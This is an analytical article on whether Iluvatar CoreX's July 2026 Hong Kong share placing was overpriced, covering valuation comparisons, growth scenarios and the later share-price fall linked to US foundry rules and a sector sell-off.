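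Biren is the closest comparison because it placed shares in the same market in the same week. Its placing price valued it at about HK$120 billion, or RMB103 billion. Its first-half revenue was RMB1.236 billion, according to 财经杂志's *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026), so its buyers paid about 42 times annualised revenue. Investors paid roughly 40% more for each renminbi of Iluvatar CoreX's sales than of Biren's. One possible reason is that Biren, unlike Iluvatar CoreX, was on the US Entity List.

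Investors in mainland China paid more. *大跌20%，国产算力被错杀了* (董, 2026) reported that Moore Threads was worth just under RMB200 billion on 7 September, after its shares had fallen 20% in a day. That was still about 58 times its annualised revenue, the same multiple as Iluvatar CoreX's in July. By September, Iluvatar CoreX's multiple had dropped to about 41. So HK$476 was expensive compared with Biren but ordinary by mainland standards, though many mainland investors can't easily move their money to Hong Kong to exploit such gaps.

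How fast would the company have to grow to be worth that much? Suppose a buyer wants a return of 15% a year for five years, a modest demand for such a risky share. The company would then have to be worth about RMB222 billion in mid-2031. The revenue it would need depends on its profit margin and on how many times its annual profit investors are willing to pay:

revenue needed = RMB222 billion ÷ (profit multiple × profit margin)

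| Profit margin | Profit multiple | Revenue needed in 2031 (RMB billion) | Growth needed each year from 2025 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 40 | 18.5 | 62% |
| 25% | 30 | 29.5 | 75% |
| 15% | 25 | 59.1 | 96% |

Iluvatar CoreX nearly doubled its revenue in 2025 and nearly tripled it in the first half of 2026, so growth of 75% was well within its recent record. Keeping that up for six years is much harder. The middle row requires revenue of more than four times the RMB6.4 billion the company would reach in 2029 if it grew only as fast as its prospectus forecasts for the market. The 25% margin is generous too. The company's chips earned a gross margin of 43.9% in the first half, which would leave 19% of revenue for research, sales and administration, and research alone took 59%. If the company sold more shares, it would have to earn even more, because buyers in this sale would own a smaller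 part of the profit.

The buyers' best argument was Cambricon, a mainland AI chip designer worth about RMB600 billion in September. In 2024 a single unnamed customer accounted for RMB930 million, or 79%, of its sales, and its core business turned profitable that autumn. 董 explained that Chinese internet companies could no longer buy the Nvidia chips they wanted and that Cambricon had a suitable chip ready. Cambricon made RMB2.3 billion in the first half of 2026. An investor who thought ByteDance might become a similar customer for Iluvatar CoreX could buy shares at a valuation of RMB110 billion and still hope to multiply their money.

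The sceptics could point out that, of these companies, only Cambricon made a profit from its main business. Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX both owed their first-half profits to investment gains. There may also be too many competitors. Yang Jian, MetaX's chief technology officer, thinks the Chinese GPU market will support only three companies, according to 聯合新聞網's *沐曦: GPU 市場只能養三家企業* (2026). His forecast is not neutral, since MetaX would like to be one of the three, but Iluvatar CoreX had lower first-half revenue than MetaX, Moore Threads or Biren.

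Another doubt is that Iluvatar CoreX makes GPUs, which are losing market share in China to more specialised AI chips. The research firm IDC put China's AI chip shipments at about 2.0 million cards in the first half of 2026, according to 魏 (2026), in *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫*. GPU shipments fell 26%, while shipments of other, more specialised AI accelerators rose almost 80% and overtook them. Most of the drop in GPUs probably reflects Nvidia's retreat, since its market share fell to 34%, but much of the business it lost seems to have gone to makers of specialised chips.

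The company's large inventory is a weaker objection to the price than it looks. It was about 2.1 times first-half revenue, almost exactly the same ratio as at Moore Threads, and both companies were stocking up while advanced memory was scarce.

### What happened after the sale

The shares rose to HK$603.50 on the morning of the announcement, 27% above the placing price. They traded as high as HK$493 in the month to 7 September, so a buyer who held for at least several weeks could still have sold at a profit.

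The company joined the Hang Seng TECH Index, which covers the 30 largest technology companies listed in Hong Kong, on 7 September. Its board expected this to broaden the investor base and make the shares easier to trade, according to Iluvatar CoreX's *Inclusion of the Company as a Constituent Stock* (2026). Funds that copy an index have to buy its new members, which can lift the price for a while, but a weak market outweighed any such effect. The shares fell more than 10% on 24 August, the day of the company's announcement, as chip shares fell broadly, according to 证券时报's *港股芯片股普遍下挫 天数智芯跌超10%*. They fell another 11% on 7 September, when a lock-up on Moore Threads shares expired and the selling spread to some of its rivals.

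Later prices need adjusting for the capitalisation issue, which gave holders two free shares for each one they held. Shareholders approved it on 10 September, and the company almost certainly issued the new shares on 22 September, when etnet's list of filings shows that it reported a change in its number of shares. The quoted prices fit this date. The shares traded at HK$338.40 on 7 September and HK$117.40 on 29 September, which is a 65% fall before adjustment but a 4% rise after it. Shares normally start trading without the right to free ones some days before the issue, so a mid-September price could be on either basis, and the table uses none from that period.

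| Date | Reported price (HK$) | Adjusted price (HK$) | Placing buyer's gain or loss | IPO buyer's gain or loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IPO | 144.60 | 48.20 | – | – |
| 8 January, close | 156.80 | 52.27 | – | +8% |
| Peak | 887.50 | 295.83 | – | +514% |
| 8 July, close | 560.00 | 186.67 | – | +287% |
| 9 July, placing | 476.00 | 158.67 | – | +229% |
| 9 July, morning | 603.50 | 201.17 | +27% | +317% |
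| 7 September, afternoon | 338.40 | 112.80 | −29% | +134% |
| 29 September, afternoon | 117.40 | 117.40 | −26% | +144% |
| Late October | 75.80 | 75.80 | −52% | +57% |
| 12 November, midday | 80.25 | 80.25 | −49% | +66% |
| 25 November, close | 42.66 | 42.66 | −73% | −11% |
| 27 November, afternoon | 51.35 | 51.35 | −68% | +7% |

At the price of 27 November, the shares that the placing buyers had bought for HK$7.07 billion were worth about HK$2.29 billion.

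Iluvatar's shares fell by about a third between late September and late October, with no documented cause within the company. Shares in Hygon, another mainland chip designer, fell 25% in October, which suggests that investors were leaving the whole sector.

On 16 October the company proposed converting its unlisted shares, which are held by five local government funds, into H shares. The plan is for "full circulation", so it presumably covers all of them. After the capitalisation issue they numbered about 27.6 million, or 3.4% of the company, and were worth HK$2.1 billion at the late October price. The conversion would raise no money and create no new shares, but it would let the funds sell in Hong Kong. The staff partnerships can sell their much larger stake, 20% of the company, from January 2027.

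In early November, the company said it had shipped more than 80,000 chips in the first ten months of the year, etnet reported. That is about 8,000 a month, three times the pace of the first half of 2025.

The company did not say how many of the 80,000 were training chips, who bought them or what they paid. At the average price of early 2025, about RMB17,600 a chip, they would have brought in RMB1.4 billion. Actual revenue could be well above or below that, because the company now sells proportionally more cheap inference chips but also charges more for its newer ones. Either way, sales for the year seemed roughly on track for the middle row of the growth table, which assumes about RMB1.8 billion in 2026. The company was still small compared with T-Head, Alibaba's chip business, which had shipped 560,000 AI chips by April. T-Head was preparing its own Hong Kong listing, which would give investors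 another Chinese chip company to buy.

### Why the shares fell in November

Iluvatar CoreX's shares fell 47% between midday on 12 November and the close on 25 November. Biren fell 43% over the same days, while the Hang Seng Index, which tracks the wider Hong Kong market, fell about 9%. So most of the drop came from something that also hurt Biren, and only a small part came from the wider market.

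Investors had been optimistic until then. On 12 November an investment adviser quoted by etnet thought the shares could soon approach HK$100. Turmoil at Nvidia over its chief executive had drawn buyers to Chinese chip companies, and Iluvatar CoreX was still among the day's big risers on 18 November, according to etnet. Its shares fell 25% the next morning.

The most likely trigger is a rule that the US Commerce Department published on 16 November and put into force on 19 November. It limited remote access to advanced chips and tightened the checks on foundries that make chips for Chinese designers. According to 魏, a foundry making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below can no longer rely on a transistor count or a certificate from an approved packaging firm. It may take the order only if the US government has approved the designer. This closed the route by which an older design such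 as TG Gen 1 might still have qualified for production abroad.

TSMC then halted some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers get US licences, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most of the affected designers would have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive AI chip.

The shares rose two days after the US published the rule, which does not fit easily with this explanation. Investors may at first have noticed only the rule's limits on remote access, which help Chinese chipmakers. From the evening of 18 November, a rumour spread that Samsung was investigating who was behind its Chinese orders. 魏 found no confirmation of the rumour, but it may also have alerted investors to the rest of the rule.

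Trading on 19 November fits a fear about foreign foundries. The mainland foundries SMIC and Hua Hong rose by about 5% and 10%, while among chip designers Biren fell 9% and Iluvatar CoreX fell far more, according to 财联社's *半导体港股冰火两重天* (2026). Miao Tianyi, a partner at an investment firm, told 财经杂志 that Iluvatar CoreX fell further because it had kept TSMC and other foreign foundries as an option for its advanced chips, while Biren, as a company on the Entity List, already had its chips made in China.

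Iluvatar CoreX has not confirmed Miao's account. On 20 November it said that production was normal and that it worked closely with several Chinese suppliers, according to 上海证券报's *天数智芯：生产经营正常* (2026). It did not say who makes its chips or whether any come from abroad.

The foundry rule is a poorer explanation for 25 November, when Biren fell 25% and Iluvatar CoreX 19%. If the rule had been the main worry, Biren should have fallen less than Iluvatar CoreX. The night before, Nvidia had lost 5.9% and the main US index of chip shares 7.9%, etnet reported. Mainland chip shares fell about 7% that day, and the Hang Seng Index fell for a seventh day running. Biren also faced a rumour, which it denied, that its next chip needed another tape-out.

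No known announcement by Iluvatar CoreX explains the fall. 财联社 mentioned worries about new share sales, expiring lock-ups and high valuations, but investors had known about those for months, and they can't account for a 25% drop in one morning. The US rule and the sell-off in AI shares happened together, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

Investors also disagreed about how much harm the rule would do. One brokerage analyst told 财经杂志 that the market was pricing in the worst case. The new US limits could also bring in customers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to a Reuters report cited in 联合早报's *中国A股震荡趋稳 国产晶片股带动科技股走强*.

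The rebound, like the fall, was widespread. On 27 November Iluvatar CoreX rose 21% to HK$51.35 and Biren rose 19%, according to 东方财富网's *半导体板块走强 天数智芯(09903)盘中涨超22%* (2026). That week the Chinese government had promised to use state investors to steady the stock market. Iluvatar CoreX gained another 9.24% on 30 November, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong shares close higher on November’s last trading day*.

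If the gain of 27 November lasted until the close, the shares ended the month at about HK$56. A placing buyer would then have been down 65% and an IPO buyer up 16%. The latest report, 每日经济新闻's *港股芯片股走弱 天数智芯跌近7%* (2026), reported that the shares were down 6.68% on the morning of 4 December but gave no price.

### Zhipu sold again at 55% less

Zhipu, which had placed shares on the same day as Iluvatar CoreX, returned to the market in September, as soon as its 60-day lock-up ended. It offered up to 22 million new shares at HK$714 each, 55% below its July price of HK$1,588, according to 李 in *AI大模型概念股｜智譜再配股兼發CB抽水394億元，股價曾插一成可否趁低吸？*. It also sold interest-free bonds that holders can convert into shares at HK$892.50 each. The two sales together were to raise up to HK$39.4 billion, more than the July placing.

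Zhipu had its own troubles. A very cheap new model from DeepSeek had hurt its shares, and so had American accusations that Zhipu had copied the abilities of US models. By midday on the day of the announcement, the shares had fallen for ten trading days in a row, losing 38%.

Zhipu closed at HK$347 on 16 November, according to 謝金河's *黃仁勳下台導火線？* (2026). By then, a July buyer of Zhipu shares had lost 78% and a September buyer about half, but someone who had bought at the IPO price of HK$116.20 still had almost three times their money. Iluvatar CoreX's investors had a similar experience, although Iluvatar CoreX sells chips and Zhipu sells AI models. This similarity makes it less likely that Iluvatar CoreX's own business was the main reason its July buyers did so badly.

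Zhipu needed more money even though it had spent only about 35% of its July proceeds by the end of August. Iluvatar CoreX's 90-day lock-up ended on 11 October, and the company is not known to have sold shares again.

### Does the fall prove that the July price was wrong?

A share price is an average of many possible outcomes, weighted by how likely investors think each one is. For example, if Iluvatar CoreX had a 30% chance in July of winning orders that would make each share worth HK$1,200, and a 70% chance of ending up at HK$165, the fair price would have been about HK$476. A buyer at that price would still have had a 70% chance of losing about two-thirds of the money. Either a loss of that size or a large gain would therefore be consistent with a fair price.

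The buyers also could not have known when the November rule would come or what it would contain. They did know that Washington might tighten its controls, and a careful investor would have allowed for that.

However, the placing buyers had already lost half their money by 12 November, before the US published the rule. The company's sales were growing about as fast as the middle case required, and it had just reported a large increase in shipments. Investors had become less willing to pay for growth many years away. This is some evidence that the July price depended on unusual optimism about the whole sector. Hygon's shares peaked on 10 July, the day after Iluvatar CoreX signed the placing agreement, and had lost 60% by late November.

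Based on what was public in July, HK$476 looks too high. The discount to the market price was fair, but the market price made sense only with years of very fast growth, good profit margins and a reliable supply of advanced chips. The company's earnings from chips did not yet cover its research and other costs. A buyer needed good reason to expect an order like Cambricon's, and the only public evidence for one was a report from unnamed sources.

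The high price benefited the shareholders who did not sell. To raise the same HK$7.07 billion in late October, again at a 15% discount, the company would have had to sell about two and a half times as many shares, and dilution would have been 12.6% instead of 5.5%. At the closing price of 25 November, it would have had to issue new shares equal to about 26% of the number that existed before the sale. That is more than any general mandate allows, so the board would have needed a special vote.
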